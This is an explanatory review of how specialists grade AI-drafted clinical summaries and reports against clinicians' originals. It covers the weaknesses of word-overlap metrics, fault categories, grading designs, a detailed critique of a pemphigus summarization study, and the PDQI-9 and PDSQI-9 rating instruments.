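# How specialists grade AI-written clinical reports against clinicians' originals

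## What is graded, and against what

Expert grading is a common way to test how well a large language model, a program that writes text in response to written instructions, can write clinical reports. A specialist (the grader) reads a report by the model (the draft) and a clinician's report on the same patient (the original), and scores them for qualities such as accuracy and usefulness. In many studies the grader does not know which report the model wrote. Researchers use the scores to argue for or against giving clinicians such drafts to work from.

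Some of these reports condense text. Yilmaz, Koku Aksu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Local Language Models for Longitudinal Data Retrieval in Chronic Dermatologic Disease*, used a small model to condense years of visit notes on pemphigus, a chronic blistering disease, into one short summary per patient. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries from a Dutch university hospital. A discharge summary describes, for the patient's next doctor, what happened during a single hospital stay and what should follow. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* covers the shorter notes that emergency physicians write when another team takes over a patient's care.

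Other reports start from images. Tran, Schmidle and colleagues (2025), in *Generating dermatopathology reports from gigapixel whole slide images with HistoGPT*, built a model that writes pathology reports from digitised slides of skin tissue. Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, did the same for chest X-rays. The notes, slides or scans that a report is based on are its source record, and a reader can check the report against them.

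### The original as a yardstick

Clinicians' originals are the obvious comparison for AI drafts. They already exist, a clinician responsible for the patient wrote them, and a hospital mostly wants to know whether a draft is at least as good as what its doctors read today. But originals are not always good. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* (Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís et al., 2026) cites more than fifteen years of research finding that conventional discharge reports are often incomplete or late.

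An original can also be wrong, and a grader who trusts it will then penalise a correct draft. This happened in *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where 15 surgeons scored ten drafts from 1 to 5 on several qualities, with the physician's own note next to each draft. Of the 150 scores for correctness, 35 were a 1 or a 2, and 26 of those were in cases where the surgeons thought the draft had miscounted the days since the operation. Gao and colleagues then checked the day counts against the dates in the record and found that all ten drafts were right and four of the physicians' notes were wrong.

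The sample is too small for four in ten to be an estimate of the general rate. A language model screened all 4,538 physicians' notes in the collection for the same inconsistency, and the team ended with 288 flagged notes, or 6.35%. They consider this a lower bound because the screen probably missed some.

Radiologists' original reports also contain errors. Tanno and colleagues gave radiologists an X-ray with a single report, without naming its author, and asked them to correct it. For abnormal X-rays, the radiologists found at least one error in more than 10% of the originals, in both the American and the Indian data. The Indian originals for abnormal X-rays averaged slightly more errors than the AI drafts (0.15 per report against 0.12), while the American ones averaged far fewer (0.13 against 0.41). Some of the marked errors were mentions of earlier scans, which the first radiologist had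 seen and the grader had not.

Much of an original may come from outside the written record. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) split the physicians' discharge summaries for 200 admissions into 33,522 single facts and had a language model look for each one in the patient's other notes. It found direct support for only 18.8%. The remaining facts may still be correct, since they may record decisions the physician made on the day of discharge, conversations with the patient, or conclusions that no earlier note spelled out. A model that works from the notes alone cannot reproduce such facts, but it will still be marked down for omitting them when its summary is compared with the original.

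### Why word overlap cannot check a date

Graders are slow and expensive, so developers usually begin with a computed comparison of draft and original. The standard measures, ROUGE and BLEU, count shared words. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) gives the usual formulas. ROUGE-1 is the share of the original's words that also occur in the draft, and ROUGE-2 is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L takes the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the original. BLEU starts from the draft instead. With the usual equal weights it is

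BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

where p1 to p4 are the shares of the draft's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that occur in the original. BP is a penalty for brevity: it equals 1 if the draft is longer than the original, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), with r the length of the original and c the length of the draft.

In this invented example, the original reads "The patient last received rituximab in March 2021 and remains in remission." (Rituximab is an antibody drug.) One draft copies the sentence but changes 2021 to 2012. Another reads "Still in remission; latest rituximab dose March 2021." The scores below were calculated by hand from the formulas.

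| Measure | Copied sentence, wrong year | Reworded sentence, right year |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| BLEU | 0.73 | 0 |

The first draft gets the year of treatment wrong by nine years but scores best on every measure. The year counts as one word in twelve in the ROUGE formula. If the draft had given the right year but used "stays" instead of "remains", its three ROUGE scores would have been the same.

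The same thing happens with realistic reports. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model alter chest X-ray reports one feature at a time, and clinicians checked the results. Reports with a dangerous change of size or distance, such as a 3 cm mass that became an 8 cm mass, still averaged 96 out of 100 on ROUGE-L and 92 on BLEU. Reports with harmless changes to the same kind of detail averaged 71 and 49. Part of that gap arose because Li and colleagues kept the surrounding text in the dangerous pairs and cut much of it from the harmless ones. The 96 is still informative, because a real report with one wrong number would also be right everywhere else.

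Studies differ on how closely overlap scores follow clinicians' opinions in general. In the systematic review *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models*, the rank correlation with clinicians' scores for the correctness of summaries (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) is 0.125 for BLEU and 0.16 for ROUGE-L. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026), on reports of cone-beam CT scans, has absolute correlations of 0.43 to 0.45 with factual consistency and 0.53 to 0.56 with clinicians' preference. In *RadEval* (2025), neither measure had a significant relation to radiologists' error counts when all the reports were pooled, though BLEU did within individual studies. Overlap may therefore help to rank systems roughly, but it cannot show that a particular report is correct; Tran and colleagues say text similarity gives no information on that.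 Dua and colleagues also found that ROUGE-L and BLEU followed agreement on the untraceable facts more closely than agreement on the facts a model could have found.

### Three faults, and what a grader needs to see them

A false statement is a claim that the source record contradicts or does not support. Researchers call an unsupported claim a hallucination. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from simulated general-practice records. In the draft, a doctor increased the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's blood sugar control was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the blood test had not yet taken place. The draft's explanation was plausible, and the grader caught the error by checking the record.

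A grader who has only the clinician's original can see that a draft adds a statement, but not whether the statement was invented. Dua and colleagues' counts for one model, Llama-3.3-70B, add up to 6,231 facts that were in the drafts but not in the physicians' summaries. The notes supported 3,574 of them, or 57%. A grader without the notes could not tell these from the unsupported ones.

A wrong date or value is a year, dose, measurement or order of events that differs from the record. It could count as a false statement, but it often appears in an otherwise accurate sentence and is easy to miss. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) treats wrong dates and sequences as a separate class. Comparing a report with the clinician's original can reveal a disagreement, but graders need the record to tell which is right. The surgeons in Gao and colleagues' study sided with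 the wrong report.

An omission is clinically important information that is in the record but missing from the report. Identifying one requires judging importance as well as checking the record. The original shows what one clinician thought worth including, but comparing a draft with it is a very unreliable way to find omissions in discharge summaries. By Dua and colleagues' counts, Llama's drafts lacked 30,915 facts that the physicians' summaries contained, but only 4,210 of those, about 14%, were in the notes. The model had no source for the others. The comparison also misses omissions common to both documents, such as an allergy that neither mentions.

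Researchers divide faults into different categories, and may judge faults with the same name against different documents. Li and colleagues define omission, fabrication and inaccuracy against the original report. In *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of newborn intensive care, Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2026) define omission, unsupported assertion and contradiction against the full patient chart. A language model did their scoring, using a checklist that clinicians had designed. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* has only omission and commission, and commission includes both contradictions and inventions. Omission rates from these schemes are not comparable.

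The material graders can check a report against varies just as much. Tran and colleagues' pathologists had the slides, Tanno and colleagues' radiologists had the X-ray, and Shemtob and colleagues' doctors had the whole simulated record. Mehri and colleagues' graders had both summaries but not the record, and they reported no hallucinations in any of the 292 drafts. That is weak evidence that there were none, because graders without the record can't tell a plausible invented event from a real one. Mehri and colleagues reply that a family doctor who receives a discharge summary is in the same position. This is a fair defence of the method for judging how well a summary reads to its recipient, but not for judging whether it is true.

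### Designs and scales

In the most common arrangement, one grader sees both reports on the same patient. Mehri and colleagues shuffled the order of the two reports, while Velásquez-Villegas and colleagues labelled the author of each. This way, a complicated case affects both the AI draft and the clinician's original. The drawback is that each report influences how the grader reads the other. Gao and colleagues showed graders the original beside the draft but collected scores only for the draft, so the original served as the standard for judging it.

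A grader can instead judge each report alone against the source record. In Tanno and colleagues' correction task, the radiologist saw an X-ray and one report, which might be the draft or the original. Either could be marked wrong, so the task also revealed errors in the originals. Radiologists in the same study also compared the two reports side by side and said which they preferred.

Graders can also score AI drafts for one set of patients and clinicians' originals for another. No grader then sees the same case twice or can use one report as the answer key for the other. But any difference between the two groups of patients can be mistaken for a difference between the AI and the clinicians, and the difficulty of cases affects scores a lot. In Gao and colleagues' data, the same system's BLEU score, out of 100, fell from 21 on short records to 6 on long ones. An investigator would need many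 patients, assigned at random, to learn much about the writing from such a comparison.

Researchers mostly collect the judgements on rating scales, which are ordered sets of numbers for one quality, such as 1 to 5 for correctness. An anchor is a written description of what a given number stands for. Without anchors, one grader may give a report a 3 and another may give the same report a 4. For each field of the summary, Singh and colleagues use 1 for content that is complete, specific and traceable to the record, 0.5 for content that is plausible but vague, and 0 for content that is absent, wrong or unsupported.

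Most of these studies use the term "Likert scale" loosely. The psychologist Rensis Likert devised his method in 1932 to measure attitudes. Respondents say how strongly they agree or disagree with each of several statements, and the researcher adds the answers into one score. Shemtob and colleagues' graders marked agreement with eight statements, such as that the summary was useful to other clinicians, but gave their overall verdict on a separate scale of 0 to 10. Mehri and colleagues added three scores into a total between 3 and 15, but each score ran from poor to excellent and involved no statement to agree with. Yilmaz and colleagues' 10-point "Likert" scales each gave a single mark for a single quality, with no statements to agree with and no summed score. The direction of the numbers also varies, since 1 is the best answer to Shemtob and colleagues' statements and the worst score on Mehri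 and colleagues' scale.

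## Two dermatologists grade summaries of pemphigus records

In pemphigus, antibodies attack the proteins that hold skin cells together, causing blisters and sores. Doctors treat it mainly with steroids, starting at a high dose and lowering it once new blisters stop appearing. The review *Pemphigus Vulgaris and Bullous Pemphigoid* reports that remission on a low dose usually takes months, and remission without any treatment can take years. It attributes much of the remaining illness and death to complications of the treatment, such as pneumonia and cardiovascular disease. A dermatologist who takes over a long-standing patient therefore has to search years of notes to find out which drugs the patient has taken and when, what harm they did, and which safety checks are due.

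Yilmaz and colleagues tested whether a small language model could do this reading. They used the records of 30 patients at one hospital, which held 541 visit notes totaling 89,336 words, or about 18 notes and 3,000 words per patient. The model received the notes as the hospital's system stored them, including duplicated entries and inconsistent dates.

### A small model and a long template

The model was Qwen3 4B Thinking 2507, which its developer, Alibaba's Qwen team, lists at 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). That is small enough to run on a single workstation, so the hospital could keep patients' notes on its own machines instead of sending them to an outside company. The model can take in about 262,000 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. An average pemphigus record would fill less than 5% of that even at four tokens per word, so records did not need to be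 split.

For each patient, the model answered 56 prompts, each time with the complete record. Most prompts called for a single fact, such as whether the patient had ever received rituximab or the date of the last flare. Two dermatologists had annotated the same features by hand, and the model's answers had a mean accuracy of 82.25% over 1,680 tasks (30 patients times 56 features).

This model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which helped explain some of the errors. In some records, a doctor had noted only a suspicion that the patient had a certain form of the disease. Yilmaz and colleagues counted a suspicion as a "no", but the model answered "yes", and its written reasoning showed that it had treated the suspicion as sufficient. When the researchers added their definition to the prompt, the model gave the answer they wanted. They reasonably conclude that some of the errors came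 from ambiguous instructions, though a hospital would have to find each ambiguity before it could remove it.

The last prompt on the published list produced the summary. It required a single paragraph without bullet points, covering 17 items:

- the type of pemphigus and its current activity
- the dates of the last eye examination, bone density scan, tuberculosis test, hepatitis test, blood count and liver test
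- any treatment for osteoporosis, and the date of any preventive tuberculosis drug
- whether the patient had ever received rituximab, with the last date, and current steroid use
- safety problems, all treatments with their dates, and side effects
- major operations and other illnesses

Nine of the 17 items require a date. The items reflect the drugs' risks. Long-term steroid use can thin the bones and cause cataracts and glaucoma, so the list includes the scan and the eye examination. Rituximab depletes B cells, which are part of the immune system, and this can let hepatitis or tuberculosis flare up. *Treatment burden in glomerular diseases*, a review of treatment for kidney disease, recommends screening patients for both before giving it. A wrong date can affect care, because a doctor who reads that a patient had a hepatitis test last year may not order another.

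The prompt also contained rules for messy records. The model had to give the start and end year of treatment or state that they were unclear, and it had to mention suspected steroid complications. It also had to warn of a duplicate when two entries had the same date and text, and of a possible date error when they shared only the date. Clinicians would seldom include such warnings in a summary for a colleague, so the warnings probably account for part of the drafts' extra length.

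One flaw in the prompts is that they define six states of disease activity but permit only five as answers. The missing one is complete remission without treatment, the best outcome a patient can have. The model could still have described that state in the summary, which was free text. The paper prints two sample drafts, one as a good example and one as a poor one, and both get disease activity wrong.

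### What the dermatologists did

The graders gave each draft separate marks out of ten for overall quality, clinical accuracy and usefulness. Yilmaz and colleagues told them to deduct 1 to 2 points for each fault, such as an invented statement, a wrong date or an omission. A ten-point scale leaves room for these deductions, whereas on a scale from 1 to 5, two 2-point faults would reduce a perfect report to the lowest score.

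For each patient, the graders then picked which they preferred, the AI draft or the clinician's report, and they could not call it a tie.

The table below gives the results. Where a row has one figure for each of the study's two evaluations, the lower comes first. The counts of 13 and 19 were calculated from the percentages.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall quality of the drafts, mean score out of 10 | 8.23 and 8.47 |
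| Clinical accuracy of the drafts, mean score out of 10 | 7.93 and 8.20 |
| Usefulness of the drafts, mean score out of 10 | 8.47 and 8.50 |
| Preference for the AI draft, both evaluations together | 32 of 60 (53.3%) |
| Preference for the AI draft, each evaluation | 43.3% and 63.3% (13 and 19 of 30) |
| Agreement between the evaluations (ICC) | 0.648 to 0.723 |
| Correlations between the three dimensions | 0.92 to 0.97 |
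| Length of report | 105 words (clinicians), 218 words (AI) |

The six mean scores lie within 0.57 points of each other. Accuracy had the lowest mean in both evaluations, and usefulness had the highest. The correlations show that a draft with a high mark on one dimension nearly always had high marks on the other two.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. With values of 0.648 to 0.723, about 28% to 35% of the variation comes from other causes, such as one grader being stricter or the two reading a particular draft differently.

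The two evaluations had similar average scores, but the AI draft won for 13 of the 30 patients in one and 19 in the other. Based on these totals alone, the evaluations could have disagreed on as few as 6 patients or as many as 28.

Accuracy scores around 8 are also a little surprising given the retrieval test, in which the model got more than one answer in six wrong, because many of the facts in that test belong in the summary too. Yilmaz and colleagues explain that this model is better at writing a narrative than at filling in fields, and that its summaries often included information it had missed when prompted for a single feature. They may be right, but graders who overlooked errors would produce the same pattern, and these errors were not easy to spot. The model sometimes confused steroid treatments, took a fatty liver as evidence of damage from drugs, or entered "NA" for a test done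 long ago. Graders would have needed the notes to catch these errors, and at 240 words a minute, reading all 30 records once would take more than six hours.

Most of the clinicians' comments were about structure, formatting or missing details, such as particular laboratory values or treatment timelines. Yilmaz and colleagues treat these mainly as presentation problems that a better prompt could fix. That is too generous in some cases, because a missing treatment timeline can be an omission, and the graders were instructed to deduct points for omissions.

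### What the paper leaves unclear

Yilmaz and colleagues report no scores for the clinicians' reports, which is the most serious gap because the drafts' scores mean little without them. A mean accuracy of 8.2 would be impressive if the clinicians' reports had averaged 7 and disappointing if they had averaged 9.5. The graders' nearly even preferences suggest that they saw no great difference between the two, but preferences cannot replace the missing scores, because a grader may prefer a less accurate report that is easier to use.

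It is also unclear whether "Evaluation 1" and "Evaluation 2" refer to two people or two sessions, because the paper describes them both ways. The total of 60 evaluations fits either two dermatologists who each graded the 30 patients once or one dermatologist who graded them twice. Two dermatologists with two sessions each would have produced 120.

If the evaluations came from two people, the ICC of 0.648 to 0.723 measures how closely two specialists' scores agree. If they came from two sessions with the same person, it measures only that person's consistency, and a colleague might have scored the drafts quite differently. The preference results likewise reflect either two specialists' different tastes or one specialist's change of mind about at least six patients. The abstract refers to "inter-evaluator differences", which makes two people more likely.

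It is unclear which clinician-written text the graders saw. Clinicians wrote reference summaries for the study so that the researchers could compute BLEU and ROUGE, the word-overlap scores, but according to a figure caption, the primary comparisons used "the original reports". This may mean the same reference summaries in full, since the figure shows only excerpts, or it may mean reports that already existed in the hospital's files. The difference would change what the comparison tests. A summary that a clinician writes for a study, with the template at hand, should cover most of what the template lists, whereas a routine report contains whatever a doctor had time to write that day. A draft that follows a 17-item list could beat a routine report on completeness alone.

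The graders may have written some of the clinicians' summaries themselves. Two dermatologists annotated the 56 features, and it is unclear from the paper whether the same people wrote those summaries and then graded the drafts. This could bias the grades in either direction. Graders would probably recognise their own summaries and might favour them, but having already worked through a patient's record, they would also be better placed to notice a wrong date in the draft.

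Reporting guidelines already cover most of these points. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, ask researchers to describe the assessors' qualifications, instructions and agreement, and to specify how they compared the model with humans. Yilmaz and colleagues give the instructions and an agreement figure, but many others do not. Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, found that only four of the 20 studies in which people graded the summaries included a measure of agreement.

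The pemphigus paper falls short in its comparison with humans. Following a more specific checklist, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026), would have exposed the problem with the clinicians' texts, because it requires researchers to report how the reference summaries were produced and who wrote them. The checklist appeared in March 2026, possibly too late for this study, and its developers had not yet tested it on published papers. It was needed, since 211 of the 216 publications they reviewed did not refer to any reporting standard.

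### The claim that such models can outperform experts

In their abstract, Yilmaz and colleagues conclude that small, locally run models "can outperform medical experts". None of their measurements supports this. In the retrieval test, the dermatologists' annotations were the answer key, so the model could at best match them. The ten-point scores cover only the drafts, so they offer no comparison with the clinicians' reports. The drafts won 32 of the 60 preference comparisons, two more than an even split, which chance could easily produce. In one of the two evaluations, the clinicians' reports won by 17 to 13. It would be fair to say that one or two dermatologists found the drafts roughly on a par with the clinicians' reports.

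The claim's wording echoes an earlier paper that they cite, *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023). In that study, five radiologists graded summaries of radiology reports, and five hospital doctors graded summaries of patients' questions and of progress notes. For each type of text, each physician saw 100 pairs of summaries, one by the model and one by a medical expert, in random order and without labels. They marked on a five-point scale which summary was more complete, contained less false information and was more concise.

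The physicians preferred the model's summary in 36% of their answers and the expert's in 19%, and rated the two as equivalent in 45%. Excluding ties, they preferred the model's summary in about 65% of comparisons, against 53% in the pemphigus study. Van Veen and colleagues also checked both sets of summaries for errors, and found invented information in 5% of the model's and 12% of the experts'. The pemphigus paper gives no figures for such a comparison.

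Bednarczyk and colleagues doubt even the earlier claim because of the experimental design and evaluation behind it. One of their wider complaints about the field is that researchers have mostly worked with short, single documents. Van Veen and colleagues' texts were short: the radiology findings averaged between 52 and 160 tokens, depending on the collection, and the progress notes about 1,000. They left conversations between doctors and patients, which averaged about 1,500 tokens, out of the physicians' grading because they considered them too unwieldy to read. An average pemphigus record is at least twice as long as those conversations and covers 18 visits. Yilmaz and colleagues took on a harder and more realistic task with a far smaller model than the GPT-4 that Van Veen and colleagues used, so a draw would be a respectable result.

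In Van Veen and colleagues' study, the model and the experts wrote summaries of almost the same length, for instance 47 tokens against 44 for radiology reports, so the model's advantage in completeness did not come simply from writing more. The pemphigus drafts, however, were twice as long as the clinicians' reports. Some of the extra text was useful explanation, and some was commentary the prompt had not requested. Graders who had to pick one may often have been choosing between a long report and a short one.

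## Which qualities are scored

Whether a long report is better than a short one depends on which quality the grader has in mind. Yilmaz and colleagues published no definitions of overall quality, accuracy or usefulness, so their dermatologists had to rely on the ordinary meanings of the words. That is probably good enough for most reports, but not for those that do well on one quality and badly on another. Separate marks are most useful for those reports.

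### Accuracy, usefulness and overall quality

A report is fully accurate if the source record supports every statement in it and contradicts none. On this strict reading, omissions do not lower accuracy, because accuracy covers only what the report states. Graders will still want to penalise omissions, and if a study does not score completeness separately, they have to do so under accuracy, usefulness or both.

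A report can also be faithful to the record and still be false, for example when it repeats a wrong diagnosis that a doctor entered. Graders need to know in advance whether such an error counts against the draft.

Usefulness is how much a report helps a particular reader do a particular job. A summary that suits a dermatologist adjusting a steroid dose may not help a surgeon much. Usefulness is hard to define because it depends on the reader. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, which graded notes from American veterans' clinics, dropped usefulness because the researchers could not turn its definition, "extremely relevant", into something to score.

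Overall quality is a single judgement on the whole report, and the grader decides how much each good or bad feature weighs.

A report can be accurate without being useful. For example, an invented report on a pemphigus patient reads: "The patient has pemphigus vulgaris, has attended this clinic for nine years and takes medication for the disease." It deserves full marks for accuracy because every statement is true, but almost none for usefulness because it doesn't help a dermatologist decide whether to use rituximab.

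The second report gives a clear timeline of every drug, scan and side effect, but it lists the last hepatitis test as negative when the record shows it was positive. A doctor who trusted that line could give rituximab and cause a dangerous flare of hepatitis. One grader might take off one point for accuracy because 29 of the 30 statements are right, while another might take off seven. Graders could also disagree about usefulness, because the report saves its reader an hour on everything else, but the reader cannot tell which line is wrong.

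There are two consistent ways to score the usefulness of a report that contains an error. Graders can judge usefulness as if every statement were true, so that the error lowers only the accuracy score. Or they can judge it by the report's likely effect on the patient's care, in which case the report may be worse than no report. The first rule keeps the two scores separate, and the second is closer to what a hospital wants to know. Without a rule, different graders will choose differently.

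The other common set of dimensions is completeness, correctness and conciseness, which Van Veen and colleagues used. Correctness means the same as accuracy. Completeness and conciseness together cover much of usefulness, since a helpful report contains what the reader needs and little else. A grader can check both against the record more easily than usefulness. The two also conflict, so the extra length of the pemphigus drafts would have raised their completeness mark and lowered their conciseness mark. This set doesn't measure whether the report suits its reader, so a summary can do well on all three dimensions and still present nine years of treatment in a confusing order.

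Some researchers use both sets. The graders in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* scored notes on seven items, including accuracy, comprehensiveness, conciseness and usefulness, each on a three-point scale.

### PDQI-9, an instrument for notes written by people

Researchers can use an instrument that others have tested instead of inventing their own definitions. The most widely used one for clinical notes is the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which Stetson, Bakken and colleagues designed for physicians' notes (*Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)*, 2012). Its nine items cover whether a note is accurate, up-to-date, internally consistent, thorough, succinct, useful, comprehensible, organized and synthesized (meaning that it shows an understanding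 of the patient's condition).

For each item, the grader reads a one- or two-sentence description of an ideal note and gives a score from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). For accuracy, for example, an ideal note is true and free of incorrect information. The nine scores add up to a total between 9 and 45, as in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*. All nine items use the same labels, which describe only degree, so each grader has to decide alone how many errors make a note "moderately" true.

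Stetson and colleagues tested the instrument on nine hospital notes: three admission notes, three progress notes and three discharge summaries. Seven directors or assistant directors of training programs scored the notes as the gold standard, and 24 attending physicians and chief residents also scored them. Each physician also gave every note a single General Impression score.

The PDQI-9 total separated the best note from the worst (p = 0.003), and the graders agreed well, with an ICC of 0.83. Stetson and colleagues report correlations between the total and the general impression ranging from –0.678 to 0.856. Unless the minus sign is a misprint, physicians who gave higher totals to at least one note had poorer general impressions of it.

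They also calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items move together, and obtained 0.87 to 0.94. For k items with an average correlation r between them, the standard formula is

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With nine items, an alpha of 0.87 to 0.94 corresponds to an average correlation between items of roughly 0.43 to 0.64. Test designers like a high alpha because it suggests that the items all measure one thing, here note quality. It is a drawback for anyone who wants nine separate pieces of information, because the scores overlap.

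### PDSQI-9, an instrument for AI summaries

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduced PDSQI-9, a version of PDQI-9 for AI summaries of several notes. Most of its developers worked at the University of Wisconsin, and some worked at Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software. They dropped the "up-to-date" and "internally consistent" items because they thought other items covered the same content. They added an item for citations that link each statement to a note and a yes-or-no item for stigmatizing language.

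The larger change is that every score on every five-point item has its own description, or anchor. The table paraphrases three of the items. "Relevant" means relevant to the intended reader.

| Score | Accurate | Thorough | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Every statement traces back to the notes | No relevant omission | Nothing irrelevant, right level of detail |
| 4 | A statement departs from its source or timing, but diagnosis and treatment are still right | Some omissions that would be good to know | Nothing irrelevant, but some statements only possibly relevant |
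| 3 | A statement appears in the wrong context or with the wrong specificity | One omission that could affect care | Relevant, but too much or too little detail |
| 2 | One major error, falsified or invented | One omission that could affect care and several that would be good to know | Some statements relevant |
| 1 | Several major errors | More than one omission that could affect care | No relevant statements |

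Under these anchors, the invented report above with the wrong hepatitis result would get 2 for accuracy and could still get 5 for usefulness, because the useful item covers only relevance and detail. A mistake that the model copied from a doctor's notes does not count as an error.

In a study like the pemphigus one, a wrong date that leaves the diagnosis and treatment correct could lower the score by only one point, which is lenient when more than half of the template's items call for a date. A report without citations gets a 1 on the "cited" item. Clinicians rarely cite their own notes, so researchers who want to compare drafts with originals would have to leave that item out.

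The developers built their test material to contain faults. They had three models write 200 summaries from the notes of 200 patients, with three to five notes per patient. GPT-4o wrote half of the summaries, following a mix of instructions for a good summary and "anti-rules" that called for faults such as inventions and omissions. The two smaller models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B, received only anti-rules. Seven physicians then "evaluated 779 summaries" and answered 8,329 questions. The 779 must be the number of evaluations, several for each of the 200 summaries.

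The scores separated the best summaries from the worst (p < 0.001). This was an easy test because the worst came from weak models instructed to write badly. It does not establish that the scores can separate a good report from a slightly better one. The physicians agreed closely on the total score (ICC 0.867) but much less on some items.

The developers also ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying factors behind a larger set of correlated scores. They kept four factors, labelled organization, clarity, accuracy and utility, which together explained 58% of the variation. A common rule of thumb is to keep only factors that explain more variation than a single item does, which would have left only two.

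Each item's loading on a factor is roughly the correlation between the two. The "organized", "cited" and "succinct" items loaded on the first factor (0.81, 0.73 and 0.65). "Comprehensible" and "accurate" were each nearly the only item on their factor, with loadings of 0.99 and 0.98. "Useful" loaded on both the first factor (0.44) and the one dominated by "thorough" (0.39), but had no notable loading on the accuracy factor. In this sample, physicians' ratings of usefulness followed how complete and well organized a summary was, and had little to do with how accurate it was.

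The "synthesized" item did not fit with the other items. Graders were supposed to score it only when the notes contained information the model could synthesize, but they agreed unanimously on whether this was the case for only 8.5% of 117 summaries.

### Did three dimensions measure three things?

The halo effect occurs when a grader's general impression influences marks that are supposed to be separate. A grader who likes how a draft reads may give it a high mark for accuracy without checking every date, and one who is annoyed by a single mistake may mark down the organization as well.

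The three pemphigus scores may largely reflect one quality. They correlate at 0.92 to 0.97 within each evaluation, so a single underlying factor could account for 95% to 98% of their variation. By the same calculation, a single factor could account for 33% of the variation in PDSQI-9's eight five-point items.

Overall quality is meant to sum up the other scores, so its high correlation with them is expected. The correlation between accuracy and usefulness is more informative, and it was also 0.92 or above. Accuracy had a lower average than usefulness, but this is poor evidence that the graders judged the two separately. If a grader always scored accuracy half a point below usefulness, the two scores would correlate perfectly.

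A report that is good in one respect may simply be good in the others, because patients' records differ in difficulty. A short, tidy record should lead to a draft that is correct, complete and easy to use, while 40 visits full of duplicated entries should lead to one that is none of these. The PDSQI-9 data give this some support. As the notes grew longer, scores fell for thorough (correlation –0.31), succinct (–0.20) and organized (–0.19), so difficulty lowers several scores at once, though not by much. Accuracy and usefulness are also connected, since many dermatologists would call an inaccurate summary useless by definition.

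Differences in quality between the drafts cannot fully explain why the dimensions moved together. The correlation between any two dimensions was at least 0.92, but the two evaluations agreed with each other much less closely (ICC 0.648 to 0.723). An accuracy mark was therefore a better guide to the usefulness mark in the same evaluation than to the accuracy mark in the other one. Differences between drafts account for at most about 72% of the variation in any one mark, so on their own they could not have produced a correlation much above 0.72. The extra 0.2 must come from something that affected all the marks in an evaluation at once.

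A halo effect would raise the correlations between scores, but so would other things. A grader who overlooks an invented statement will give higher scores for both accuracy and usefulness. Yilmaz and colleagues also told graders to deduct points for each fault without saying which score to deduct them from. A grader who took two points off all three scores for one wrong date would raise the correlations even if a general impression of the report played no part.

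Yilmaz and colleagues already have some of the data needed to check how distinct accuracy and usefulness are. They could correlate the accuracy marks from one evaluation with the usefulness marks from the other. If the correlation is close to the agreement on accuracy between the two evaluations, the drafts did tend to be good or bad in both respects. If it is much lower, accuracy and usefulness are more distinct than they look from the marks within one evaluation.

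A better test would be an experiment in which researchers make one date wrong in a finished draft and give the two versions to different graders. The accuracy mark should fall, and the organization mark should stay the same. If the organization mark fell too, that would be a halo effect, because the arrangement had not changed. An independent count of errors against the record would also help, because accuracy marks should correlate with it more closely than usefulness marks do.

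Graders can sometimes separate dimensions. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial of software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, graders scored 18 pairs of notes with PDQI-9. The AI notes scored slightly lower than the clinicians' on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83) and clearly higher on organization (4.67 against 3.89). Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but with a pure halo effect the same notes would have scored higher on both items. The separate accuracy factor in the PDSQI-9 data also suggests that graders can separate dimensions, but the developers had planted different kinds of faults in different summaries, which made the dimensions easier to tell apart than in ordinary drafts.

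For the pemphigus drafts, it seems safest to treat the three averages as one finding reported three times.

### One overall mark or a sum

If the dimensions carry separate information, researchers have to decide how to combine them. They can ask graders for an overall mark, as Yilmaz and colleagues did, or add up the item scores.

Readers can check how a sum was reached, and every grader uses the same weights. But high marks on some items make up for low marks on others. Suppose a grader scores the report with the wrong hepatitis result on PDQI-9 and gives it 2 for accuracy and 5 for everything else, for a total of 42 out of 45. A second report is correct throughout but a little wordy and loosely arranged, and gets 3 for succinct, 3 for organized and 5 for the rest. Its total is 41, one point lower than the report with the dangerous error.

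When giving an overall mark, a grader can base it on one fatal error. But other people can't see how the grader weighed the report's strengths and weaknesses, and first impressions and a preference for fluent prose can influence the mark more easily.

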